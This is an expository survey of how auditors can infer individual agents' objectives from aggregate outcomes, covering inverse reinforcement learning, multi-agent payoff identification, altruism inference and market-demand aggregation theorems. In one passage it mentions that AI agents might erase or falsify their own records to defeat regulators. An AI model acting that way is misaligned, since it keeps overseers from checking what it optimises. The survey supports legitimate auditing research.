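# Recovering individual AI agents' objectives from the aggregate outcomes of many interacting agents

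## What does it mean to recover an objective from a collective outcome?

Recovering objectives from collective outcomes is an inference problem that economics, game theory and machine learning share. Many agents, which may be people, firms or programs, act at once, each pursuing its own objective. An outside observer, the auditor, sees only the combined result of their actions, such as a market price, the number of cars on a road or the density of a crowd, and tries to infer what the individual agents wanted. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, dates the economic branch of the problem to 1915, when Philip Wright noticed that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upward instead of downward because it was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Computer scientists came to the problem later through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function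 from an agent's behaviour, assuming the agent pursues it well.

The problem now also arises with AI agents. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider markets in which software buys, sells and bargains with little human oversight. They warn that although such agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Companies train the most advanced models privately, so a regulator may have little evidence of the agents' objectives besides the market's behaviour.

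### From objectives to aggregates

An objective is a quantity an agent acts to maximize, such as profit or a score, or to minimize, such as travel time. It is also called a reward function or payoff. Objectives lead agents to strategies, which are rules for choosing actions, and the strategies together produce joint play, the full record of who did what. Theorists usually assume that joint play is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The aggregate outcome is a measurement of joint play that sums or averages over the agents. The auditor starts from this measurement and tries to work back through joint play and strategies to the objectives.

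Suppose 100 vehicles cross a town every morning by one of two identical roads. A road with n vehicles takes 10 + n/10 minutes to travel, so with 50 vehicles on each road, every trip takes 15 minutes. The auditor's counters, one on each road, show an even split over the year.

Selfish drivers would produce a 50/50 split. A driver who switches roads at 50/50 becomes the fifty-first vehicle on the other road and takes 15.1 minutes instead of 15, so nobody moves. At any other split, a driver on the busier road gains by switching. A coordinator who assigns routes to minimise total travel time would also produce a 50/50 split, since the total is 1,500 minutes at 50/50, 1,500.2 at 51/49, and higher still for more uneven splits. Drivers who don't care how long they take and choose by coin toss would produce it on average.

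Daily counts can distinguish the coin-tossers from the coordinator, because the coin-tossers split exactly 50/50 on only about 8 percent of mornings, while the coordinator does so every day. But the counts can't rule out that the coin-tossers are selfish. If the other 99 drivers all toss coins, both roads have the same expected travel time, so a selfish driver does no worse by tossing a coin too. Universal coin-tossing is therefore a Nash equilibrium among selfish drivers.

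Something similar happens in markets. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers, restricted only from selling below cost or buying above their own valuation. The auctions still achieved close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade. An efficient market is therefore weak evidence that anyone in it is maximising anything. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* replies that these traders are more rational than they look, because their behaviour improves their position even if it doesn't maximise it. That seems fair, since refusing to trade at a loss is already part of an objective, and in this experiment it accounts for much of the efficiency.

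Two sets of objectives are observationally equivalent if they produce the same probability distribution of observable data, following the definition used in economics (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008). Because the definition compares whole distributions, chance variation in a particular sample doesn't matter. An objective is identifiable if no other admissible objective would produce the same distribution. If it isn't identifiable, then however much data the auditor collects, they can only narrow the possibilities to a feasible set, which contains all the objectives consistent with the observed behaviour.

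What can be recovered depends on which candidates count as "admissible". Lewbel stresses that identification always requires a model, which restricts in advance what could have generated the data. An auditor who assumes that there is no coordinator and that no driver chooses a road by coin toss can conclude from the even split that the drivers are selfish, but only because those assumptions exclude the other explanations. A question about objectives can still have an answer when the objectives themselves can't be identified. Under Dufour and Hsiao's definition, it is enough that the answer is the same for all observationally equivalent candidates. The traffic counts are consistent with both selfish and unselfish drivers, but they do rule out that all hundred strongly prefer the left-hand road.

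### Where the information goes

Some information about the agents' objectives is lost at the first step, because several objectives can produce the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the agents have no preferences. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a payoff table full of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium, since no player can gain by deviating. Less trivial objectives can also fit the same behaviour. For instance, adding a constant to every payoff changes no choice. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) makes the same point for a single agent, noting that even exact knowledge of an expert's behaviour does not determine the expert's reward.

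The next step is from strategies to joint play, where one game can have several equilibria. de Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, uses the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. When there is room for only one, either firm could be the one to enter under the same payoff functions, and Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which. An auditor who sees one airline fly a route while its rival stays away may infer that the rival has higher costs, when the two had only settled into one of the equilibria.

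*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) also shows this in populations of AI agents. It simulated groups of 24 agents that chose words according to a large language model's probabilities. Agents met in random pairs and each picked one of two words; matching raised both scores and failing to match lowered them. Every agent therefore had the same objective, and the game had two obvious stable outcomes, one for each word. When the words were "her" and "his", groups built on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups built on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although the four models had nearly identical leanings before any interaction. For another pair of words, Llama agents on their own favoured one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other, so consensus on a word is poor evidence that the members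 preferred it.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the results of earlier experiments of this kind were observationally equivalent to data leakage, since the models might only be reproducing what they had read about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers with cases in which a population of Llama agents reached a consensus and then, unprompted, abandoned it for the other word. A model that recalled one fixed answer should have stuck to it. Such cases are the right kind of evidence against a charge of observational equivalence because the two explanations predict different results.

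The last step, summing, hides who did what. There are about 10^29 ways to choose which fifty of the hundred vehicles take the left-hand road, and the counters read the same for all of them. Averaging also hides individual differences. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2022) notes that population-level inference recovers the population's average reward. If half of a crowd likes company and the other half avoids it, the average may be close to indifference, even though nobody in the crowd is indifferent.

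Summing can also help. In the entry game, which firm enters depends on the equilibrium, but the number of entrants is one in both. de Paula describes how Bresnahan and Reiss, studying car dealers, and Berry, studying airlines, modelled the number of firms in each market so they didn't have to explain which firm entered. This works because each firm's entry hurts the other. Where entry helps the other firm, the two equilibria can be "both enter" and "neither enters", which have different numbers of entrants.

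### More data, and good forecasts

More data of the same kind would not solve these problems. Even a thousand years of counts on the two roads would not let the auditor distinguish selfish drivers from coin-tossers. This is a problem of identification, which concerns what the auditor could learn from an unlimited supply of the kind of data at hand, whereas estimation concerns how close a finite sample gets to that.

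Barbara and colleagues separate the two questions by treating the feasible set as the thing to estimate and asking how many observed rounds of a two-player game that takes. With n actions per player and a tolerated error of ε, the number grows roughly as n/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. This holds if the players use each of their chosen actions reasonably often. If a player never uses an action, the auditor can conclude only that it is no better than the ones the player does use, but if the player uses it once in a million rounds, it must be exactly as good. A sample of ordinary size can't distinguish these two cases, even though their feasible sets are far apart. Even a perfect estimate gives the auditor only the feasible set, which still includes the table of zeros.

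Inferred objectives can also be wrong even when they predict the observed behavior well. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) tested their method on Chicken, a game in which two drivers approach a crossing and each wants the other to swerve. They gave it data from one equilibrium, in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. The method returned a game in which the first driver prefers to swerve and the second prefers to go straight, whatever the other does. This game predicts the observed play perfectly, but it contains no conflict between the drivers. If the second driver started to swerve, the first would go straight, but the inferred game wrongly predicts that the first would keep swerving.

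Their auction experiment measured how much the mistake reduces earnings. A bidder using a flexible neural-network model of the inferred payoffs earned 87 percent of the ideal amount against the original opponents and 79 percent against new opponents with lower valuations. A bidder using a model with a single unknown, its valuation of the item, earned 98 and 99 percent. The second model did better because it allowed fewer objectives, and the true one happened to be among them.

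### What the auditor might have to work with

Much therefore depends on the kind of data. From least to most informative, roughly, an auditor might have:

1. aggregates only;
2. aggregates under changing conditions;
3. each agent's actions;
4. an agent's internal records;
5. the agents' responses to the auditor's own tests.

The second kind reveals much more than the first. Say roadworks add four minutes to the right-hand road. Selfish drivers shift until both roads take 17 minutes, which happens with 70 vehicles on the left and 30 on the right. The coordinator stops at 60/40, because one more vehicle on the left would delay the other drivers by more in total than it saved its own driver. Coin-tossers stay at 50/50 on average. This one change separates three explanations that no amount of counting could separate before. Wright's pig iron example works the same way. In Lewbel's textbook version,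 changes in income move the demand curve along the supply curve and so reveal the supply curve's slope, provided that income does affect demand.

One change may not be enough if the auditor considers more explanations. Twenty selfish drivers among eighty coin-tossers also average 60/40 during the roadworks, just like the coordinator's fleet. A second, milder delay of two minutes would tell the two apart, because the coordinator would split its fleet 55/45 while the mixed population would still average 60/40. Records of each vehicle's route would also work, since in a mixed population they would show twenty vehicles always taking the faster road and the rest ignoring which road is faster.

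Internal records, such as the travel times a vehicle's software predicted and the costs it compared, are more direct evidence of the objective, if the auditor can obtain and trust them. Hadfield and Koh point out that much of the information regulators would need about AI models is now proprietary, and that agents might be able to erase or falsify their own records.

The ranking is only rough, because the variety of situations observed can matter more than the detail of each observation. In Chicken, the method was given every action of both players but still recovered the wrong game, because the data came from only one situation. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove more generally that in some games, an observer who watches one fixed interaction cannot reliably find a good strategy against the player it is studying, even with infinitely many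 observations. They propose having the observer join the game and vary its own play, choosing the moves whose responses will be most informative.

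## How much does an agent's full behaviour reveal about its objective?

The best data an auditor can get by observation alone is a complete record of every agent's actions in every situation that comes up, for as long as needed. This removes the problems caused by summing, but several objectives can still lead to the same behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning has fairly exact results on how many, and these are clearest for one agent acting alone.

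### One agent, one environment

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). The environment then moves to a new state s', with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's policy π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, where each step counts γ times as much as the step before, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Suppose the auditor knows all of this except the rewards.

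Suppose a delivery robot is either at its depot or at a customer's door. Each minute it can stay or drive to the other place, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One possible objective gives the robot a reward of 1 for every minute it begins at the customer's door. Another gives 9 for driving to the customer, −9 for driving away, and 0 for staying in either place. A robot that starts at the depot, drives to the customer and stays there receives a discounted total of 9 under both objectives. The two objectives rank all possible plans in the same order from either starting place, so the robot behaves the same way under both.

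Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result that adding γφ(s') − φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s' doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, whatever number φ(s), called a potential, is assigned to each state. In the robot's case, the potential is 10 at the customer's door and 0 at the depot. Along any path, the potentials all cancel except that of the starting state, which no action can change. They wanted a safe way for designers to speed up training by using potentials to give a learning agent hints without changing what it ends up doing. For an auditor, the same theorem means that behaviour can't reveal whether such hints are part of the objective.

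A perfect optimiser reveals even less, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more, because how often it takes each action depends on that action's value. Under the softmax response model, the agent in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where Q(s,a) is the total reward it can expect after taking a, and τ is its noise level. If it takes one action half as often as another, the Q-value of the less frequent action is lower by τ log 2, or about 0.69τ.

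Taking logarithms turns this model into a formula for the reward. The softmax rule gives τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of being in state s (strictly, τ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q/τ) over all actions). The total Q(s,a) is in turn the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. Combining the two gives

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

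The auditor sees π but not V. For any choice of V, with one number per state, the formula gives a reward function for which the observed policy is exactly the softmax response. With 100 states and five actions, the auditor has 500 rewards to find, and the observed policy leaves 100 degrees of freedom. This is the same freedom as adding potentials to the reward.

### The same agent somewhere else

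The shaping terms cancel only because they match the way actions lead from state to state. If the environment changes and the objective doesn't, they stop cancelling.

The ordinary record cannot distinguish the two objectives, but closing the road out of the depot can. After the closure, a robot that chooses "drive" at the depot stays where it is. Under the first objective, it now has no reason to prefer driving to staying. Under the second, it still collects 9 each time it chooses "drive" there, because that objective rewards the action whether or not the robot arrives anywhere, so it keeps choosing "drive" all day.

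Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that observing a softmax agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines its reward up to an added constant. "Sufficiently different" has a precise meaning. If two rewards both fit the behaviour in both environments, their difference must be a shaping term in each, so there must be potentials φ and ψ with

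φ(s) − γE₁[φ(s')] = ψ(s) − γE₂[ψ(s')]

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in the first and second environments. If only constant potentials satisfy these equations, no real ambiguity is left. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknown potentials, so the equations must have rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of them are independent. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the earlier conditions in this way. The robot has two states, so it needs rank 3, and the road closure provides it. A change that leaves every action leading where it led before, such as repainting the depot, would add nothing.

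The leftover constant matters only if the agent can end the process, because then it decides whether carrying on is worthwhile.

### Wanting something and being good at getting it

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the noise level τ. If τ is unknown, doubling it and every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a careful agent with weak preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences. Flipping the signs of τ and all the rewards also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the same behaviour fits an agent that dislikes being at the customer's door and systematically picks the actions that are worst for its own objective.

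Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) made this into a general argument in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. The auditor sees only the behaviour the two produce together. If a robot drives to the customer and stays there, it might be rewarded for being there and plan well. It might instead be rewarded for being at the depot and plan as badly as possible, or have no goal and run a fixed routine. Road closures don't help distinguish these explanations, because the auditor can define each planner to reproduce the robot's behaviour in every environment.

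Armstrong and Mindermann show that an auditor can't rely on the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour to identify its goals, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program. Any explanation has to be able to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. An explanation that specifies the policy and gives the agent no goals is only a few instructions longer than that program. The true explanation, which includes the agent's actual goals and biases, could well be longer, since it contains information that the behaviour alone doesn't. An auditor who prefers short programs may therefore reject the true explanation.

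They conclude that an auditor needs some assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour. The best reply is to accept this and ask how weak the assumption can be. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan, 2019) assumes that an agent plans in the same way across many tasks, and either that the rewards of some tasks are known or that the agent is close to rational. It trains a neural network to imitate the planner, then uses the network to infer the unknown rewards. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximations that made the planner learnable reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it.

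The reply still seems right in principle, though. If someone offers the robot a known payment for a known task and it does the task well, the worst-possible planner is no longer a serious candidate, as long as the robot plans the same way the rest of the time. A software auditor will often find that assumption about planning easier to accept than one about the software's objective.

### Other players as part of the environment

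In a game, a player whose opponents keep to fixed strategies is in the same position as an agent acting alone, because the opponents are part of how the environment responds. Fu and colleagues call the player's problem the induced Markov decision process. Its rewards and transitions are those of the game, averaged over what the other players do. Everything above applies to this process, but the reward the auditor recovers is also averaged over the other players' actions.

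Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this means when players respond by softmax. In a game of a single round, write R(a,b) for what a player earns from action a when the opponent plays b, μ(a) for how often the player takes a, and ν(b) for how often the opponent takes b. Then

Σ ν(b)R(a,b) = τ log μ(a) + a constant,

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions. The player's behaviour fixes the left-hand side and nothing finer.

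Suppose two food vans each choose between the beach and the park every morning. The first van goes to each place half the time, and an auditor wants to infer the second van's objective. The second van has a noise level of 1 and always earns 0 at the park. It may like company, because two vans draw a crowd, and earn 2 at the beach only when the first van is there too. Or it may avoid competition, and earn 2 at the beach only when the first van is away. In both cases it earns an average of 1 at the beach, so it goes there with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Daily records therefore could not distinguish these opposite motives, however long they were kept.

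Now the first van starts going to the beach every day. Once the second van has adjusted, the company-seeker goes to the beach with probability 0.88, since it is sure to earn 2 there. The avoider now earns nothing in either place and goes with probability 0.50. The first van's change of habit serves the same purpose as the road closure did for the robot.

As games get larger, the number of payoffs to learn quickly outgrows what an agent's behaviour against one fixed opponent reveals. If two players have ten actions each, each player has a table of 100 payoffs, but its behaviour against that opponent supplies only nine independent numbers about the table. Fu and colleagues describe the auditor as recovering a single row of the table, or a weighted mix of rows.

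Objectives are even harder to recover when the players are perfectly rational. Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt, a coordination game between two hunters. In their numerical version, each hunter earns 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hares, and nothing if they choose different animals. If both always hunt stag, the inferred game can lack any need to coordinate, just as the game inferred from Chicken lacked the conflict between the drivers.

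Noise in the hunters' choices can make it possible to recover the coordination problem. Suppose the hunters share one payoff table, the first has noise level 2 and hunts stag 78 percent of the time, and the second has noise level 1 and hunts stag 89 percent of the time. Each hunter's behaviour gives one equation about the table. Solving the two equations shows that the payoff for hunting stag is about 3 higher than for hunting hare when the other hunter chooses stag, and about 1 lower when the other chooses hare. These differences correctly identify the coordination problem, although the four payoffs themselves are still unknown. The method works because the hunters have different noise levels. If their noise levels were equal, they would hunt stag equally often and the two equations would be the same.

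Freihaut and Ramponi also favour the softmax model on the grounds that it leaves a game with only one equilibrium, which is true only if the players are noisy enough. In this stag hunt with both noise levels at 0.2, there is one quantal response equilibrium in which both hunters nearly always hunt stag, and another in which both hunt hares more than 99 percent of the time. The formula above still holds in either equilibrium because it needs only the opponent's actual play. Having more than one equilibrium becomes a problem when an auditor pools records from several pairs of hunters who have settled into different equilibria, because the pooled frequencies don't match any equilibrium.

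### Conditions for recovering the payoffs

One way to close the gap is to assume more about the payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses, so both players' behaviour depends on the same payoff table. The paper also assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features (in a routing game these might be distance, tolls and delay), so the auditor has to find only d weights.

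A player with m actions gives m − 1 equations, one for each action compared with a baseline action, and an opponent with n actions gives n − 1. Each equation sets a difference in average payoff equal to the noise level times the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and is linear in the unknown weights. The observed play determines the weights uniquely if and only if these m + n − 2 equations have rank d, the number of weights. With ten actions each, there are 18 equations, so the auditor can recover at most 18 weights, far fewer than the 100 separate payoffs. Even with fewer than 18 weights, the rank can be less than d, for instance if two features have the same average effect against the strategies the players use.

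The food van example shows how much the zero-sum assumption narrows the possible objectives. If the second van's gain were the first van's loss, a first van that splits its time evenly would have to be indifferent between the beach and the park. The second van's payoff at the beach would therefore be 1 whether or not the first van was there. This would rule out both motives in the example without any change in either van's behaviour.

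The auditor counts how often each player takes each action over N observed rounds, puts the frequencies into the equations and solves for the weights by least squares. Liao and colleagues prove that the total squared error in the payoff table is then at most of order (m² + n²)/N, ignoring a smaller term for the desired confidence. If both players have twice as many actions, the same bound requires about four times as many rounds. When the rank condition fails, the method keeps every set of weights within a size limit that nearly satisfies the equations. As N grows, this collection shrinks towards the feasible set, but no further. In games with many states, each state adds its own equations for the same weights, so a varied record helps here as well.

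One suggested application is auditing pricing algorithms, but the theory doesn't yet cover this because competing sellers are not in a zero-sum game. Two sellers who both raise their prices can both gain at their customers' expense, whereas a zero-sum model assumes that one seller's profit is the other's loss.

A recovery result by Freihaut and Ramponi has a similar weakness. They show that a player's rewards in a zero-sum game become identifiable up to a constant if each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the opponent's. But with such payoffs, a player's best action never depends on what the opponent does, so neither the van that seeks company nor the one that avoids it could exist. Their guarantee for estimating feasible rewards also requires many samples. The number grows with the product of the players' numbers of actions,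 and it increases sixteenfold each time the probability of the rarest action halves.

### Keeping the whole feasible set

Barbara and colleagues estimate the whole feasible set of objectives without assuming features or softmax noise. They assume only that each player comes within some tolerance α of its best response, because very rare actions cause trouble when players are exactly optimal.

Suppose payoffs range from −1 to 1, and a player uses one action in 5 percent of rounds and another in the rest. If the player is exactly optimal, the two actions must be equally good. With a tolerance of 0.02, the rare action may be worse by up to 0.4, since 5 percent of 0.4 is 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.2, it could be worse by up to 4, but payoffs can differ by at most 2, so the auditor learns nothing from its use about how bad it is. With a tolerance, the constraint loosens gradually as an action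 gets rarer, instead of disappearing all at once when the player stops using it.

The number of rounds needed for an error of at most ε grows roughly as n/(ε²α), where n is the number of actions per player. Barbara and colleagues prove that for small ε no method can do fundamentally better, whether or not the game is zero-sum. A player that might be off by a hundredth of a point therefore requires ten times as much data as one that might be off by a tenth.

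This requires the auditor to state the assumption about rationality openly, as a number. A larger tolerance requires less data but rules out fewer objectives, and at a tolerance of 2 on this scale every payoff table is feasible. The estimated set is also easy to use, because a list of linear inequalities describes it. An auditor can check whether a suspected objective satisfies these inequalities. To find out whether an agent gains from a rival's losses, the auditor can check whether every table in the set gives the same answer.

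### Caring about others

Some of the objectives that an auditor would most like to detect concern other agents' rewards, as when a seller's program gives weight to a competitor's profit. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask whether behaviour can separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about the others. In their model, agent i in a group of n agents acts on the reward

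r_i + λ_i × (the average of the other members' r_k),

where r_i is its intrinsic reward, which depends on the state and its own action, and λ_i is its altruism level. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 values the others' average welfare as much as its own, and one with λ = −1 is as keen to harm the others as to help itself. If everyone has λ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and if everyone has λ = n − 1 they all share one objective.

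Altruism of this kind can show up only over more than one round. The other agents' intrinsic rewards depend only on their own actions and the state, so agent i cannot affect those rewards in a single round. It can help or hurt the others only by changing the state they face next, for instance by passing a cook an ingredient or standing in front of the stove.

Even if the auditor already knows every altruism level, observing one group leaves the intrinsic rewards open to shaping, just as with the lone robot. But an agent's companions are part of its environment, so moving it to another group changes the dynamics it faces without changing its objective. Villin and Dimitrakakis extend the single-agent rank condition to this setting. If the altruism levels are known and a selfish agent acts in two groups whose members behave differently enough to meet the condition, its rewards are determined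 up to a constant. For an agent that cares about others, an unknown shift in each state can remain, because its behaviour also reflects the others' rewards, which the auditor hasn't yet determined.

If every agent appears in two such groups, that ambiguity disappears too, and the auditor no longer needs to know the altruism levels in advance, because the record determines them exactly. It also determines each intrinsic reward up to a constant. If the auditor guesses agent i's altruism wrongly, they must adjust i's intrinsic reward to keep fitting the behaviour. The adjustment depends on which agents i is with, so one that works in the first group fails in the second. Three groups are enough for four agents who work in threes, since everyone appears at least twice in {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 4}.

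Their first experiments used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. The auditor received 200 records of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided among the four groups of three that four agents can form. Their preferred method estimated altruism with an error of 0.352 from one group and 0.024 from four, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. Two existing methods, given records from only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313, the second much worse than random guessing.

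A correct model of the agents' mistakes can partly make up for a lack of variety. A second method from the same paper assumes that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, which is how the simulated agents actually chose their actions. Its error was only 0.059 with a single group, but it did worse in four-player games, where its performance declined as the data grew. An auditor of real agents also won't usually know that their model is correct.

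A second experiment simulated a restaurant kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef wanted to cook, one wanted to deliver meals, and one wanted both. After estimating the chefs' rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the estimates to act at a chosen level of altruism, from strongly hostile to strongly helpful. With records from all three pairings, the partner had almost the same effect on the remaining chef as one using the true rewards (an error of 0.025, against 0.330 with records from a single pairing). With an existing method's estimates, increasing the partner's altruism didn't help the other chef and sometimes did harm, because the estimates were wrong about what that chef wanted.

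The model assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, but people favour friends and allies, and a program might protect one competitor's profits while undercutting all the others. Moving such an agent to a new group would change its objective as well as its surroundings, so the argument would no longer hold. Villin and Dimitrakakis also admit that the rank condition is hard to check in practice and that an observer can't usually choose the groups, which is one reason for auditors to run their own tests.

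### When agents misjudge each other

The altruism model also assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards. Most of the methods in this section must assume at least that each agent responds to what the others actually do. If an agent is wrong about the others, its behaviour reflects that mistake as well as its objective.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives the example of two cars side by side, one of which wants to move into the other's lane. Both drivers are wrong about which lane the other is aiming for, so both hold back and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's objectives will conclude that both want to stay where they are. This conclusion explains the deadlock perfectly but gives bad predictions of what the cars will do next.

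In Khan and colleagues' model, each agent has its own view of the game, made up of its true objective and its estimates of everyone else's. It works out a Nash equilibrium of the game it believes it is in and plays its own part. The observer therefore sees actions taken from different imagined games, which together need not be an equilibrium of any game. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Khan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the error of a method that assumes shared knowledge. The lower bound depends on how much the agents' views differ, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. In their simulations of such games, the usual method got much worse as the views diverged, while their method handled larger differences.

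A model that doesn't assume agents know each other's objectives has many more unknowns. With ten agents, the auditor has to infer 100 objectives instead of ten, because each agent has its own objective and an estimate of each of the other nine. The fitting problem is also non-convex, so a search can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Shared knowledge is a special case of this larger model, so the larger model's best fit is always at least as good. A better fit is therefore not by itself evidence that the agents misunderstand each other.

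A mistaken belief can also produce the same behaviour as a different objective. Suppose the second food van likes company and goes to the beach 73 percent of the time. If it correctly believes that the first van is there half the time, its reward for company must be 2. If it wrongly believes that the first van is there only a tenth of the time, the reward must be 10. The auditor can recover only the belief multiplied by the reward. Khan and colleagues similarly note that an observer can't improve an estimate of one agent's belief about another if small changes in that belief wouldn't alter what the agent does.

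Observing the agents for longer may help where a larger model can't. A van owner who goes to the beach often enough will notice how often the other van is there, and the two drivers may each eventually see the other edging towards the line. If their behaviour changes after they've had the chance to notice, the auditor has some evidence that they were mistaken before. If the cars still stay in their lanes, it is more likely that the drivers wanted this outcome.

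## What do market prices reveal about individual traders' preferences?

The methods described so far start from a record of what each agent did. The public record of a market usually contains much less, often just a price for each good and the total quantity sold. Economists have spent half a century working out what such data imply about individual traders, and their first general result was discouraging.

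### Almost any market demand is possible

In the standard model of exchange, each trader starts with an endowment of goods to trade at the going prices. They spend the endowment's full value on the bundle they like best. Their excess demand is that bundle minus the endowment, so it is positive for goods they buy and negative for goods they sell. Market excess demand, z(p), is the sum of all traders' excess demands at prices p. The market is in equilibrium when z(p) is zero for every good.

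Market excess demand must have three properties. It is continuous under the usual assumptions about preferences. It depends only on relative prices, because doubling every price also doubles the value of traders' endowments, so they can afford the same goods as before. It also satisfies Walras' law, p·z(p) = 0. This means the goods traders want to buy are worth exactly as much as the goods they want to sell, because each trader spends exactly what their endowment is worth.

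Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu proved between 1972 and 1974 that essentially nothing can be added to this list. Toda and Walsh (2024) give Debreu's version of the theorem in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*. Suppose prices are scaled to add up to 1, and f is any continuous function of positive prices that satisfies p·f(p) = 0. Then for any ε > 0, there is a group of traders, as many as there are goods, whose excess demands add up to f(p) wherever every price is at least ε. These traders are ordinary in that their preferences are continuous, they always want more, and they prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one.

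An auditor can therefore learn very little about individual traders from their combined excess demand. The excess demand of a million traders in ten goods is a function of this kind, so some group of ten traders would produce the same excess demand at all but the most extreme prices. Even an auditor who knew the whole function couldn't tell whether it came from the million traders or the ten. In a real market, the auditor sees only one set of prices on any one day, and learns only that excess demand is zero at those prices.

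The auditor also can't use market demand to check whether the traders are maximising anything. If a single maximiser buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B, they won't later buy B when they could have afforded A. Economists call this rule the weak axiom of revealed preference. Market demand can violate it even if every trader obeys it, because of income effects. When the price of wheat rises, wheat farmers become richer, and they may keep more wheat for themselves even though it now costs more. With enough traders who have different endowments and tastes, such effects can add up to almost any pattern.

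Mantel proved in 1976 that a version of the theorem holds even when preferences are homothetic, meaning that a trader who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. Toda and Walsh point out that the theorem doesn't rule out other restrictions, such as limits on the number of goods or on how endowments relate to preferences. An auditor would need independent reasons to believe that these restrictions hold.

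### Two populations with the same demand

Giving every buyer a fixed budget in money would remove the wheat farmers' problem, because price changes couldn't alter anyone's income. Even then, different preferences can produce the same market demand.

Suppose two populations each have 100 buyers, and each buyer has 10 dollars to spend on two goods. In the first population, every buyer spends 5 dollars on each good, whatever the prices. In the second, 50 buyers spend everything on the first good and the other 50 spend everything on the second. Both populations spend 500 dollars on each good at every price, so they buy the same total quantities. Observing total purchases at different prices therefore cannot show whether each buyer wants both goods or only one.

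Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, work out exactly when this happens for buyers with homothetic preferences and fixed budgets. They describe each buyer by an expenditure function E(p), the lowest cost of reaching one unit of satisfaction at prices p. The market then behaves like a single buyer whose expenditure function satisfies

ln E(p) = Σ βₖ ln Eₖ(p),

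where βₖ is buyer k's share of all the money. Two populations with the same total budget have the same market demand if and only if these weighted averages agree, apart from an added constant that only changes the units of satisfaction. In the example, every buyer in the first population has ln E = ½ ln p₁ + ½ ln p₂. In the second, half the money belongs to buyers with ln E = ln p₁ and half to buyers with ln E = ln p₂, which gives the same average.

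The difference between such populations can matter greatly to a regulator. In another of the paper's examples, buyers with 3 dollars in total spend 1 dollar on the first good and 2 on the second at every price. A new tariff raises the first good's price from 1 to 32 and lowers the second's from 64 to 32. If all the buyers have the same tastes, the change hurts them as much as losing 1.50 dollars at the old prices. If one buyer has 2 dollars and wants only the second good, while another has 1 dollar and wants only the first, their combined net gain is about 1.03 dollars. (The paper gives 63/32, or 1.97, but its own formula yields 33/32.) A regulator therefore can't tell from market demand alone whether the tariff helps or harms the buyers overall.

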